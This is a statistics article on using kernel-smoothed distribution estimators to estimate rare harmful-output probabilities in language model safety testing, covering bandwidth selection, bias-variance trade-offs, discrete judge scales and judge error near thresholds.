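# Smoothed distribution estimators for rare harmful-output probabilities: what they gain in small samples and how to set the bandwidth

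## The probability to be estimated and the two estimators

A smoothed distribution estimator estimates the probability that a random quantity lies above (or below) a given value. The usual estimate is the share of a sample that lies above the value. A smoothed estimator replaces the count used to compute that share with a sum of weights, so that observations close to the value, on either side, contribute fractions. Statisticians developed the method in the 1960s for general use. It could be used in the safety testing of language models, where harmful outputs are rare and every output costs money to generate and grade.

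An evaluator might grade 300 outputs from a model for harm and find one harmful output or none. The evaluator wants to estimate how often the model would produce a harmful output over a much longer run, but has at most one example to go on. The sample may well contain near misses, though, and the case for smoothing is that it uses this information, which a simple count of harmful outputs ignores.

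### Scores, thresholds and what the evaluator samples

The severity score, X, is a number given to each output, higher meaning more harmful. Often a second language model, acting as judge, supplies it. The threshold, t, is the score above which an output counts as harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used two arrangements of this sort. For 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark they took the score of the benchmark's own judge, which runs from 0 to 1, and called an output harmful at 0.75 or more. To measure sycophancy and hallucination they had a large open model score each reply from 0 to 100, and counted the reply when both the trait and the coherence of the text reached 50. (On a continuous scale it makes no difference whether a score exactly at the threshold counts.)

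The quantity to estimate is the exceedance probability, p = P(X > t). Its meaning depends on what the evaluator chooses to vary from one draw to the next. One design keeps the prompt fixed and randomly samples many replies from the model. Then p is the risk for that one prompt, and it can be small without being zero. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 requests. When they took a single greedy reply per request, built from the most likely next word at each step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When they drew 10,000 random replies per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

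The other design draws many prompts from some population and takes one output for each. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study models that always emit the top-ranked token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. They estimate the chance that a random prompt triggers one particular token, at rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Here p describes the whole population of prompts, within which the risk can vary greatly. Angell and colleagues reworded each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated risk was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the worst paraphrase.

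The same mathematics applies to both designs if the draws are independent. Thirty replies to each of ten prompts are not 300 independent draws from a population of prompts, and an evaluator who treats them that way will usually understate the error.

### The empirical estimate

If k of the n outputs score above the threshold, the empirical estimate of p is k/n. This is one minus the empirical distribution function at t, the empirical distribution function being the share of the sample at or below a given value. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, set out its properties for engineers who estimate the failure probability of bridges and aircraft. It is unbiased, meaning that it equals p on average over repeated samples, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Dividing that by p gives the relative standard error:

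√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small.

The expected count, np, is the average number of harmful outputs in a sample of size n. For rare events, relative accuracy depends almost entirely on np. A million outputs at p = 0.000001 and a hundred outputs at p = 0.01 both have an expected count of one, and both give a relative standard error of about 100%.

Suppose the true p is 0.001 and n is 300. The expected number of harmful outputs is 0.3, and the relative standard error is about 180%. The chance that all 300 outputs fall below the threshold, making the estimate zero, is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. There is a 22% chance that the sample contains exactly one harmful output, which makes the estimate 0.0033, more than three times too high. In the remaining 4% of samples, the estimate is 0.0067 or higher. None of the possible estimates is close to 0.001, because they are all multiples of 1/300. By Beck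 and Zuev's formula, reducing the relative standard error to 10% would take 1/(0.001 × 0.1²) = 100,000 outputs.

An evaluator does not know p, and so does not know the expected count np. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, point out that using the observed count in place of np to judge the estimate is circular, because the observed count is a reliable guide to np only if np is already large. For example, inferring from thirty harmful outputs that np is near 30 and that the estimate is fairly good presupposes a large np. With one harmful output in the sample, an evaluator can hardly tell whether the expected count was 0.3 or 3.

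Zero is the most common result in the example and the most awkward. Moriyama (2024) observes in *On tail inference in iid settings with nonnegative extreme value index* that events that have never happened often have a probability above zero, yet a method with no prior information estimates it at exactly zero. An estimate of zero also can't be compared with others on a logarithmic scale, which Parulekar and Liu consider a practical obstacle when evaluators compare estimators across many orders of magnitude. The evaluator can still report an upper limit on p, but an estimate of zero doesn't distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion.

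### The smoothed estimate

The smoothed estimate of p is

(1/n) Σ K((Xᵢ − t)/h),

where the sum runs over all n outputs. K is the running total of the kernel, a symmetric bump of area one, here the standard normal curve. It climbs from 0 for scores far below the threshold to 1 for scores far above it, and equals one half at the threshold itself. The bandwidth, h, sets how wide the climb is, in units of the severity score. As h shrinks to zero the climb becomes a step and the formula gives back the empirical estimate.

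Kernel smoothing was first used to estimate a density (the curve whose area gives probabilities). *A Review of Kernel Density Estimation with Applications to Econometrics* (Zambom and Dias, 2012) traces it to Rosenblatt in 1956 and Parzen in 1962. *Some New Estimates of Distribution Functions* (Nadaraya, 1964) built on Parzen's work to approximate the distribution function, and Watson and Leadbetter published on the same estimator that year. Integrating the estimated density up to a point, as *Bandwidth Selection for Nonparametric Distribution Estimation* (Hansen, 2004) does, gives the smoothed distribution function. Papers on this estimator mostly define it for the probability below a value, with (t − Xᵢ) inside K. Because the kernel is symmetric, subtracting that version from one reverses the sign inside K and gives the formula above.

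The table illustrates the weights using five invented scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 70. Each column gives the weight of each output at one bandwidth.

| Score | h = 0 (empirical) | h = 2 | h = 5 | h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 69 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 66 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 55 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
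| **Estimate of p** | **0.20** | **0.23** | **0.26** | **0.29** |

At h = 5, the output that scored 72 counts as two thirds of a harmful output because it barely exceeds the threshold. The one that scored 69 counts as 0.42, and the one that scored 20 contributes nothing at any of these bandwidths. If the judge had given the top output 68 instead of 72, a small change for a noisy grader, the empirical estimate would fall from 0.20 to zero, while the smoothed estimate at h = 5 would fall from 0.26 to 0.20.

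However, smoothing helps only if some outputs score within a few bandwidths of the threshold. With a normal kernel, an output five bandwidths below the threshold gets a weight of about three in ten million. If all 300 outputs in a sample score that low or lower, the smoothed estimate is positive but practically zero.

### Bias, variance and two measures of error

Imagine the evaluator repeating the whole exercise many times with fresh samples. The bias of an estimate is the gap between its average over those repetitions and the true p, and its variance is the average squared distance from its own average. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance from p, and it splits exactly into the two:

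MSE = bias² + variance.

The empirical estimate has no bias, so its MSE is just its variance, p(1 − p)/n. Hjort and Walker (2000), in *A Note on Kernel Density Estimators With Optimal Bandwidths*, point out that it has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator when the statistician assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. A smoothed estimate can therefore have a lower MSE only if it is biased, and the bias stays small only if the density of scores changes gradually around the threshold. The evaluator needs some reason to believe that this assumption holds for the judge and the model.

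Smoothing reduces variance because the estimate no longer depends so heavily on which side of the threshold a few outputs fall. In the empirical estimate, each output contributes 0 or 1, so when harmful outputs are rare, one more output crossing the threshold can change the estimate severalfold. With a positive bandwidth, all outputs near the threshold contribute intermediate amounts. These outputs outnumber the harmful ones, and a small shift in any one score changes the estimate only slightly.

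Smoothing also adds bias, which grows with the bandwidth h. With a normal kernel, the smoothed estimate is on average equal to the probability that a score plus random normal noise with standard deviation h exceeds the threshold. When the threshold is in the upper tail, more scores lie just below it than just above it, so the noise moves more scores up across the threshold than down, and the estimate is too high on average. In Hjort and Walker's approximation, adapted to the normal kernel and the exceedance probability, the bias is −½h²f′(t), where f′(t) is the slope of the score density at the threshold t. This slope is negative in the upper tail, so the bias is positive, and doubling the bandwidth roughly quadruples it.

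To see the size of this effect, suppose the scores are normally distributed and the threshold is set so that p = 0.001. With a bandwidth of 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, the smoothed estimate averages 0.0012. At 0.5 standard deviations it averages 0.0029, nearly three times the true value. At one standard deviation it averages 0.014, and its variance is about double that of the empirical estimate because the kernel gives weight to so much of the main body of scores. At a rare threshold, then, a wider bandwidth lowers the variance only while the bandwidth stays fairly small.

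Hjort and Walker put the two effects into one expression. For a normal kernel, leaving out smaller terms, it reads

MSE ≈ p(1 − p)/n − h f(t)/(n√π) + ¼h⁴f′(t)²,

where f(t) is the density of scores at the threshold. The leading term is the error of the empirical estimate. The middle term is the saving in variance, which grows in proportion to h, and the last is the squared bias, which grows with the fourth power of h. Near zero the saving is always the larger of the two, so for a smooth density some positive bandwidth beats plain counting. The expression alone does not guarantee that the improvement is big enough to matter, or that an evaluator with 300 scores can find the right bandwidth.

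For rare events, MSE can favor an estimator that ignores the data. An estimator that always returns zero has an MSE of p², which is 0.000001 at p = 0.001. The empirical estimate from 300 outputs has an MSE of 0.0000033, more than three times as large. The zero estimator has the lower MSE whenever the expected count is below about one. MSE also treats underestimates and overestimates alike, although their consequences differ. Parulekar and Liu note that an underestimate can miss a real failure mode, whereas an overestimate leads to false alarms and misdirected auditing effort. A lower MSE at a rare threshold is therefore useful only if the estimator still responds to the data, and it also helps to know whether the remaining error is toward underestimation or overestimation.

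Much of the literature on bandwidths uses the mean integrated squared error (MISE), which adds up the MSE over every possible threshold. *Exact mean integrated squared error and bandwidth selection* (Oryshchenko, 2018) splits it in the same way, into integrated squared bias and integrated variance. MISE is a suitable measure for estimating the whole distribution, but a bandwidth that does very well on it can still be a poor choice for an evaluator with one threshold far out in the tail, because the middle of the distribution dominates the total. The variance of the empirical estimate is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the median score and about 0.001 at a threshold that one output in a thousand exceeds.

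## Checking whether the severity scores can be smoothed

The smoothing formula gives an estimate for any list of numbers, but the estimate is useful only if the distribution of scores is nearly continuous around the threshold and the outputs just below the threshold resemble those just above it. Many graders of harmful text fail the first condition by design, and recent audits of these graders cast doubt on the second.

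### Graders with few possible scores

Smoothing adds no information when the grader only answers yes or no. Suppose it labels harmless outputs 0 and harmful ones 1, and the evaluator smooths around a threshold of 0.5 with a bandwidth of 0.25. Each harmful output then gets a weight of 0.98 and each harmless one 0.02, so the estimate still depends only on the number of harmful outputs. If there are none, the estimate is 2.3%, which comes entirely from the choice of bandwidth.

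Judges with only a few score levels are nearly as bad. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge that Angell and colleagues used gives only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They did not smooth these scores. The table shows what smoothing would do, using the study's threshold of 0.75, a bandwidth of 0.25 and invented score shares that make the true exceedance probability 0.1%.

| Score | Share of outputs | Weight | Added to the estimate (percentage points) |
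|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.97** |

The estimate is almost ten times too high. Each output scored 0.5 counts as 16% of a harm, so 5% of such outputs add 0.8 percentage points. The refusals, scored at zero, are three bandwidths below the threshold, but together they still add more than the true probability. The harmful outputs are exactly at the threshold, so each counts as only half a harm. A larger sample doesn't help, because the error is all bias.

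A narrower bandwidth doesn't help much either. As it shrinks, the excess disappears but the halving remains, and the estimate approaches 0.05%. Moving the threshold to 0.625, midway between two levels, removes the halving. But at a bandwidth of 0.03, narrow enough to exclude the scores of 0.5, the weights are practically 0 and 1, so the evaluator is in effect just counting. Smoothing needs a bandwidth at least about as wide as the gap between possible scores, which is a quarter of the whole range on a five-level scale, and a density that changes little over that width.

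The rubric version of StrongREJECT is only slightly finer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes a judge that decides whether the model refused and rates the reply from 1 to 5 for specificity and for convincingness. A refusal scores zero. Any other reply scores the average of its two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the score can take nine values. A reply rated 5 for convincingness and 1 for specificity scores 0.5, as does a reply rated 3 on both, though one may be much closer to causing harm than the other.

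Some measures of bad behavior are much finer. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, score runaway replies by their number of tokens and repetitive replies by a formula based on the share of distinct word sequences. A judge that gives whole numbers from 0 to 100 can also be fine enough, with the threshold set at 69.5 if a score of 70 counts as harmful. But its scores have to be spread across the scale. In tests on the general quality of replies, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' ratings bunched near the top and were often tied.

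An evaluator with access to the judge's probabilities can get finer scores. *TrustJudge* (2025) replaces the most likely level with the average of all levels, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. This separates replies that would otherwise tie. It also changes what the score measures, because an average of 0.5 can come from a judge that puts all its probability on 0.5 or one that splits it evenly between 0 and 1. The evaluator must also set a new threshold for these scores.

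### Lumps and the ends of the scale

Even a fine scale can have a lump, a single value that many outputs share. Refusals at exactly zero are the usual case. A lump four bandwidths below the threshold does no damage unless p is tiny, since each output in it gets a weight of about 0.00003. A closer one can swamp a small p, as the refusals in the table did. The evaluator can keep it out by splitting the probability:

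P(X > t) = P(X > 0) × P(X > t | X > 0).

The evaluator estimates the share of nonzero scores by counting and smooths only within the nonzero scores, which gives every refusal a weight of exactly zero. This split also keeps refusals from distorting the bandwidth. Many bandwidth rules start from the spread of the whole sample, which gives little information about the scores near the threshold when nine tenths of the outputs are refusals.

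Smoothing causes a different bias near the ends of the scale. It gives some weight to outputs just below the threshold and takes some from those just above. These effects cancel where the density is flat, but if the threshold is near the top of the scale, too few outputs lie above it to cancel the added weight, and the estimate is too high. Tenreiro (2013), in *Boundary Kernels for Distribution Function Estimation*, shows that when the density does not fall to zero at the end of the scale, the bias near that end is proportional to h, rather than h² as elsewhere. With a normal kernel and a flat density, the estimate is on average 8% too high if the threshold is one bandwidth below the top, and 40% too high if it is half a bandwidth below.

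Tenreiro's remedy is a boundary kernel, which changes shape near the end of the scale. The simplest version applies to kernels that reach exactly one bandwidth, h, to each side. When the threshold is closer than h to the end of the scale, the evaluator uses that smaller distance as the bandwidth. The bias is then of order h² again, and the variance stays below that of the empirical estimate. Standard boundary kernels from density estimation don't guarantee this, and very close to the end they can do worse than counting. Tenreiro assumes a continuous distribution, so none of these kernels handles a cluster of scores at exactly 1.

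Changing the scale can have the same effect. An increasing transformation g does not change the exceedance probability, because P(X > t) = P(g(X) > g(t)), so the evaluator can smooth on whichever scale has the more gradual density. The logit, log(x/(1 − x)), maps scores between 0 and 1 onto the whole real line. Scores of exactly 0 and 1 go to minus and plus infinity, where their weights are exactly 0 and 1, so the refusals drop out without special treatment. For token counts, which have a long upper tail, a log scale makes the bandwidth a ratio (say, 10% either side of the threshold) and usually flattens the density. Transformations can also help in setting the bandwidth, but they can't fill a gap in the scores, such as when a judge never gives a score between 0.5 and 0.75.

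### Kernels made for counts

Some kernels are designed for whole-number data. *Consistent second-order discrete kernel smoothing using dispersed Conway-Maxwell-Poisson kernels* (Huang, Sippel and Fung, 2020) describes one that spreads each observed count over the neighboring whole numbers. It uses the Conway–Maxwell–Poisson (CMP) distribution, a version of the Poisson with a separate parameter for its spread. The kernel's mean stays at the observed count, and all its weight concentrates on that count as the bandwidth shrinks toward zero.

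One of their tests is close to the evaluator's problem. They took six known distributions with one to three peaks, drew 1,000 samples at each of three sizes from each distribution, and estimated the probability of exceeding the 99th percentile. They measured error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means an estimate ten times too high or too low. The table gives the range of average errors across the six distributions. The averages exclude estimates of zero, for which the error is infinite.

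| Kernel | Error, n = 20 | Error, n = 100 | Estimates of zero, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 1.28–2.79 | 0.37–0.59 | 26–34% |
| Binomial | 1.17–4.37 | 0.40–0.98 | 0.1–1.8% |
| CMP, bandwidth from a reference distribution | 0.38–1.52 | 0.24–0.77 | none |
| CMP, bandwidth from cross-validation | 0.60–0.96 | 0.32–0.39 | none |

With 100 observations, the expected count is at most one, and plain counting gives an estimate of zero in more than a third of samples. The cross-validated CMP estimate was typically wrong by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4, which is useful for so little data. With 20 observations, it was typically wrong by a factor of 4 to 9.

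These discrete kernels suit severity scores that are actual counts, such as the number of tokens or dangerous steps in a reply. But like normal kernels, they assume that neighboring values have similar probabilities. That assumption fails on a five-level harm scale, where one level may be fifty times as common as the next.

### Do near misses say anything about harms?

Even if the scores are fine enough and the evaluator has dealt with the lumps, smoothing still assumes that the number of near misses is informative about the number of harms. The sample can hardly test this when scores rarely exceed the threshold, because it usually contains nothing above the threshold to compare the near misses with.

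The assumption fails if a model either refuses or complies in full. A narrow bandwidth then reproduces the empirical estimate, and a wide one adds a small fixed amount for every refusal. A cluster of scores just below the threshold causes a larger error. If a model often gives hedged, harmless replies that score in that range, and almost never goes further, smoothing counts each one as a fraction of a harmful output.

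Published evidence is mixed on whether the middle of the scale is empty. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used panels of judge models to sort 13,389 replies from 19 models to protein-design prompts, only some of them risky. Full compliance made up 52.8% of replies and outright refusal 29.1%. Partial compliance, where the reply leaves things out and adds caveats, made up 15.8%, and replies that deflected the request without openly refusing made up 1.1%. So the middle isn't empty, but most of it is partial compliance. These figures pool all the models, and refusal rates ranged from under 1% for some to about 95% for another, so the middle for any single model could look very different.

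Results from repeated runs suggest there may be a gap between low and high scores. In *Bloom*, which presents Anthropic's tool for automated behavior tests, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) ran each of 50 scenarios five times and scored the model's behavior from 1 to 10. Scenarios with high or low averages gave steady scores, while those with middling averages varied a lot and could "tip either way". An average of 5 may therefore come from a mixture of 2s and 8s, or from a single wide hump. The standard deviation, which is the measure they report, can't distinguish between the two.

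Near misses can also be harmless replies that the judge scores too high. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that judges recognize refusals well but overrate empty affirmations, such as a reply that promises a step-by-step guide and then stops. One judge gave replies that only repeated the prompt an average of about 4.7 out of 5. A cluster of such replies around the threshold reflects the judge's tendency to overrate a compliant tone, and its size need not track the number of usable instructions.

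The best check is to look at the scores on both sides of the threshold in data where harms are common, taken from a less guarded model or from more provocative prompts. If the scores thin out gradually, the smoothness assumption is at least plausible for the model under test. This is still a judgment, because safety training may have changed the shape of the distribution as well as shifted it.

### Judge error near the threshold

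Judges look reliable when most of the cases are easy. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), replies that people had rated completely harmless got average scores of 0.035 from the fine-tuned judge and 0.039 from the rubric version. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested harder cases, using 6,642 outputs that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had scored above 0.5, mostly from attacks on four open models. People then graded these outputs from 1 (harmless) to 5. Grade 1 was the most common, and each higher grade was less common than the one below it. Other judges did little better than guessing on these outputs. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, JailJudge ranked a harmful reply above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

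That test deliberately removed the easy refusals, and attacks produce odd text, so the figures overstate how often judges err in ordinary use. But a smoothed estimate draws its information from the same region that the test covers. Gupta and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern on 40 hand-labeled transcripts. Their best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores. Agreement was most consistent at the two ends of the scale, but their cut-off of 7 borders on the middle.

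Small changes to the judge's instructions can also move outputs across a threshold. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewording the safety policy changed the pass/fail verdict on 2.9% to 7.4% of items. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. If even a tenth of the 2.5% rate carried over to a sample with p = 0.001, false alarms would outnumber real harms by more than two to one.

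Repeat scoring has given mixed results. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scored the same outputs three times and found that each model's average barely changed. However, single scores can vary a good deal even when the average is stable, and a tail estimate depends on single scores. When Gupta and colleagues scored each transcript five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, whereas GPT-5's scores varied widely, and more so on transcripts with higher averages.

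Random judge error acts like extra smoothing, because a normal kernel with bandwidth h has the same effect, on average, as adding noise with standard deviation h. If the judge has already added independent noise with standard deviation s, the total standard deviation of the noise is √(s² + h²). If severities are normally distributed and the true p is 0.001, judge noise of 0.3 standard deviations raises the average estimate to 0.0015 before any smoothing, and adding a bandwidth of 0.4 raises it to 0.0029. Averaging several scorings of each output reduces s, but it doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time. Those require human grading of outputs near the threshold.

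### Checklist before smoothing

1. Compare the gap between possible scores with the widest acceptable bandwidth. If the gap is wider, report the empirical estimate.
2. Place the threshold midway between two possible scores.
3. Count lumps at 0 or 1 separately and smooth the rest.
4. If the threshold is within about two bandwidths of the end of the scale, use a boundary kernel or a logit scale.
5. Plot scores from a related model or prompt set with more harms, and look for a gap or a sudden drop at the threshold.
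6. Rescore the outputs near the threshold and have people grade a sample from each side. If the verdicts are unstable or the human grades don't rise with the score, fix the judge first.

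## What smoothing gains across the whole distribution

For scores that pass these checks, the accuracy gained from smoothing is best understood in terms of the mean integrated squared error (MISE), which is the expected squared error added up over all thresholds. A short formula shows how MISE depends on the bandwidth, the sample size and the shape of the distribution.

### Deriving the formula

We use the distribution function F(x), the probability of a score at or below x, because it simplifies the derivation and leaves the squared error unchanged. As before, f is the density of the scores, f′ is its slope, and K is the running total of the kernel k, which here has variance one. An output with score X contributes K((x − X)/h) to the estimate of F(x).

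**Bias.** The average contribution is ∫k(v)F(x − hv)dv, which is F averaged over a window around x. For small h,

F(x − hv) ≈ F(x) − hv f(x) + ½h²v²f′(x).

Averaged over the kernel, v gives zero and v² gives one. The bias is therefore about ½h²f′(x).

**Variance.** Hjort and Walker show by integration by parts that the average squared contribution is 2∫K(v)k(v)F(x − hv)dv. Expanding F as before gives F(x) − hψf(x), where ψ = 2∫vK(v)k(v)dv. Subtracting the squared average, about F(x)², leaves a variance of F(x)(1 − F(x)) − hψf(x) for one contribution. The mean of n independent contributions has 1/n of that variance.

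**Adding up over thresholds.** Squared bias plus variance gives the error at x. Integrating it over all x, and using the fact that f integrates to one, gives

MISE(h) ≈ V/n − hψ/n + h⁴R/4,

with V = ∫F(x)(1 − F(x))dx and R = ∫f′(x)²dx.

V/n is the MISE of the empirical estimate, and V increases with the spread of the scores. The constant ψ depends only on the kernel. *Improved Density and Distribution Function Estimation* (2017) gives it as ∫K(x)(1 − K(x))dx, which is positive for any ordinary kernel because K lies between 0 and 1. For the normal kernel it is 1/√π, about 0.56. R measures roughness and is large when the density has steep sides.

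### The best bandwidth

Hanebeck (2020), in *Nonparametric Distribution Function Estimation*, finds the best bandwidth by setting the derivative of this expression to zero. With a kernel of variance one, −ψ/n + h³R = 0, so

h* = (ψ/R)^(1/3) n^(−1/3).

Substituting h* into the formula gives

MISE(h*) ≈ V/n − ¾ψ^(4/3)R^(−1/3)n^(−4/3).

At this bandwidth, the squared bias cancels a quarter of the reduction in variance, so the mean squared error falls by the remaining three quarters. With a bandwidth more than 1.59 times as wide as this one, the estimate has a larger mean squared error than counting.

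The rate n^(−1/3) matters because most kernel software is written for estimating densities, where the best bandwidth shrinks more slowly, as n^(−1/5). Hjort and Walker quote the usual rule for normal data, 1.059 standard deviations times n^(−1/5). They prove that in large samples such a bandwidth oversmooths so much that the smoothed distribution function falls outside any standard confidence band around the empirical one. Oversmoothing already does harm at ordinary sample sizes. For normal scores and a normal kernel at n = 300, the density rule lowers MISE by 6% relative to the empirical estimate, while the best bandwidth lowers it by 15%. At n = 1,000, the density rule raises MISE by 7%.

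Lando and Tedesco (2026), in *Nonparametric Inference Based on Expected Order Statistics*, also used a bandwidth rule designed for densities. In their simulations with a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with two degrees of freedom), smoothing had a larger average error than counting at n = 50 and n = 100. It also tended to do worse on mixtures of two well-separated groups, because it put probability in the empty gap between them.

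### Why the gain is second-order

The empirical estimate's error is of order n^(−1), and the gain from smoothing is of order n^(−4/3). The gain as a share of the error therefore shrinks as n^(−1/3), halving each time the sample grows eightfold. The gain is second-order because it leaves the leading error term, V/n, unchanged, so the two estimators are equally efficient in the limit. But because n^(−1/3) falls slowly, Hansen concludes that smoothing may still bring a meaningful gain in finite samples.

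When the ratio of two errors tends to one, it no longer shows which method is better. Hodges and Lehmann (1970), in *Deficiency*, proposed instead counting the extra observations the less accurate method needs to match the other, which is its deficiency. Applied to normal scores and a normal kernel, the formula in Berg and Politis (2009), *CDF and survival function estimation with infinite-order kernels*, gives the empirical estimate a deficiency of about 1.19n^(2/3). This number grows with the sample size n but shrinks as a share of it.

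Reiss proved in 1981 that the deficiency tends to infinity if the bandwidth is well chosen. Falk (1983), in *Relative efficiency and deficiency of kernel type estimators of smooth distribution functions*, calculated the deficiency at a single point, which shows when a given kernel estimate is more accurate there than the empirical estimate in large samples.

All these results describe averages over repeated samples, but an evaluator has only one sample. Shirahata and Chu (1992), in *Integrated Squared Error of Kernel-Type Estimator of Distribution Function*, studied the error within a single sample and concluded that smoothing brings no essential gain. The sampling error can have the same sign as the smoothing bias or the opposite sign, so the two may add up or partly cancel. In a large sample, this chance effect is bigger than the average gain by a factor of order n^(1/6). So as the sample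 grows, the probability that smoothing has helped in any particular sample tends to one half. Convergence is slow, though, since n^(1/6) is only 2.6 at n = 300. The average is still the right basis for choosing a method before seeing the data, but an evaluator can't assume that smoothing improved a particular estimate.

### Normal scores: the formula and the exact error

For normal scores with standard deviation σ, V = σ/√π and R = 1/(4√π σ³). With a normal kernel, the best bandwidth is 1.59σn^(−1/3) and the relative gain is 1.19n^(−1/3). The gain doesn't depend on σ, so it is the same whether the judge scores from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

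Chacón, Monfort and Tenreiro (2018), in *Fourier methods for smooth distribution function estimation*, give the exact MISE for this case. For σ = 1, dividing it by the MISE of the empirical estimate gives

√(1 + h²) − h + n[√(4 + 2h²) − √(1 + h²) − 1].

The table compares the formula with the minimum of this expression. The last column is the deficiency, also from the exact expression.

| Sample size | Best h (standard deviations) | Gain by the formula | Exact gain | Extra outputs the empirical estimate needs |
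|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 26% | 21% | 26 |
| 300 | 0.22 | 18% | 15% | 55 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 12% | 11% | 121 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 6% | 5% | 556 |

The formula overstates the gain from smoothing in small samples because it omits a variance term, (h²/n)∫f(x)²dx. For normal scores, this term equals h²/2 times the empirical estimate's error. At n = 100 it reduces the gain by about 5 percentage points, which is most of the discrepancy.

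These gains apply when the evaluator knows the best bandwidth. Oryshchenko ran simulations that estimated the bandwidth from each sample, and the normal kernel's gain at n = 100 was about 19%. Estimating the bandwidth therefore loses little of the gain when the scores are normally distributed.

A bandwidth that is too wide is worse than one that is too narrow. At n = 300, half the best bandwidth still gives a gain of 10%, but double the best bandwidth makes the MISE 29% larger than that of the empirical estimate.

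### Other shapes

The normal distribution is close to the best case for smoothing. A density with steeper sides has a larger R, and the gain is proportional to R^(−1/3). If a third of the scores sit in a spike one tenth as wide as the distribution around it, R is 113 times as large as for the normal distribution alone. The best bandwidth is then about a fifth as wide, and the gain given by the formula at n = 100 falls from 26% to 7%.

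Oryshchenko calculated the exact MISE for fifteen test distributions, all mixtures of normal curves. The table gives the largest reductions in MISE that an evaluator who knew the true distribution could get by choosing both the bandwidth and a kernel from a family based on the normal curve. The last column gives the simulated reduction for the ordinary normal kernel with a bandwidth estimated from the data.

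| Shape of the distribution | Best, n = 50 | Best, n = 100 | Best, n = 200 | Best, n = 400 | Ordinary normal kernel, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30% | 28% | 25% | 24% | 19% |
| Mildly skewed | 26% | 23% | 21% | 19% | 15% |
| Two overlapping humps | 23% | 18% | 15% | 13% | 16% |
| Narrow spike with a few widely spread scores | 14% | 13% | 12% | 11% | 9% |
| Two separate humps | 12% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 9% |
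| Strongly skewed | 9% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Spike on a broad base | 9% | 7% | 5% | 4% | 4% |

Severity scores from a model that usually behaves well probably look most like the strongly skewed case, with a steep peak at low scores and a long upper tail. A 5% gain at n = 100 is equivalent to grading about five more outputs. At n = 400, the ordinary normal kernel gains 3%, equivalent to grading about thirteen more. Unless grading is very expensive, an evaluator could grade the extra outputs instead of smoothing.

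On a log or logit scale, such scores may move closer to the top of the table, but the gain is then in error summed over the new scale, which spaces the thresholds differently. In Hansen's simulations at n = 30, the formula's best bandwidth was usually close to the true best one but was much too narrow for the strongly skewed distribution, which is another reason to transform such scores.

The gain from smoothing falls faster as the sample grows when the density has fine detail. For a broad hump with five narrow spikes on it, the best reduction is 24% at n = 50 and only 5% at n = 400. Smoothing the spikes away helps in a small sample, but in a larger one the error it introduces outweighs the benefit. A judge that often gives round scores such as 70, 75 and 80 could produce a spiky distribution like this.

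### Choosing a kernel

The choice among ordinary kernels hardly matters. Jones (1990), in *The performance of kernel density functions in kernel distribution function estimation*, notes that the uniform kernel is optimal in theory and that several other popular kernels do virtually as well. With a uniform kernel, an output's weight rises linearly from 0 to 1 as its score passes through the window around the threshold. At variance one, ψ is 0.577 for the uniform kernel and 0.564 for the normal, so the theoretical gain is about 3% larger with the uniform kernel (for example, 20.6% instead of 20%).

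The difference is also small in Oryshchenko's exact calculations, where the normal kernel's MISE was at most 0.83% above the uniform kernel's across the fifteen distributions and was lower by 2% or more for some of them. An evaluator can therefore choose between the kernels on practical grounds. The uniform kernel gives exactly zero weight to any output more than 1.73 bandwidths below the threshold, which is useful when a large group of refusals lies far below it.

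Higher-order kernels make more difference, which is why the best reductions for normal scores exceed the 21% that the normal kernel can reach at n = 100. They cancel more bias terms by giving some outputs negative weights. A kernel of order 2r has a bias of order h^(2r), which allows a wider bandwidth, of order n^(−1/(4r−1)). The relative gain shrinks only as n^(−1/7) with a fourth-order kernel.

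Negative weights are awkward for estimating a small probability. The fourth-order version of the normal kernel gives an output scoring two bandwidths below the threshold a weight of −0.03. If the sample contains several such outputs and none with higher scores, the estimated probability of harm is negative. Oryshchenko describes corrections that restore a valid distribution function, as do Berg and Politis, but setting a negative estimate to zero discards the information that smoothing was meant to extract from near misses.

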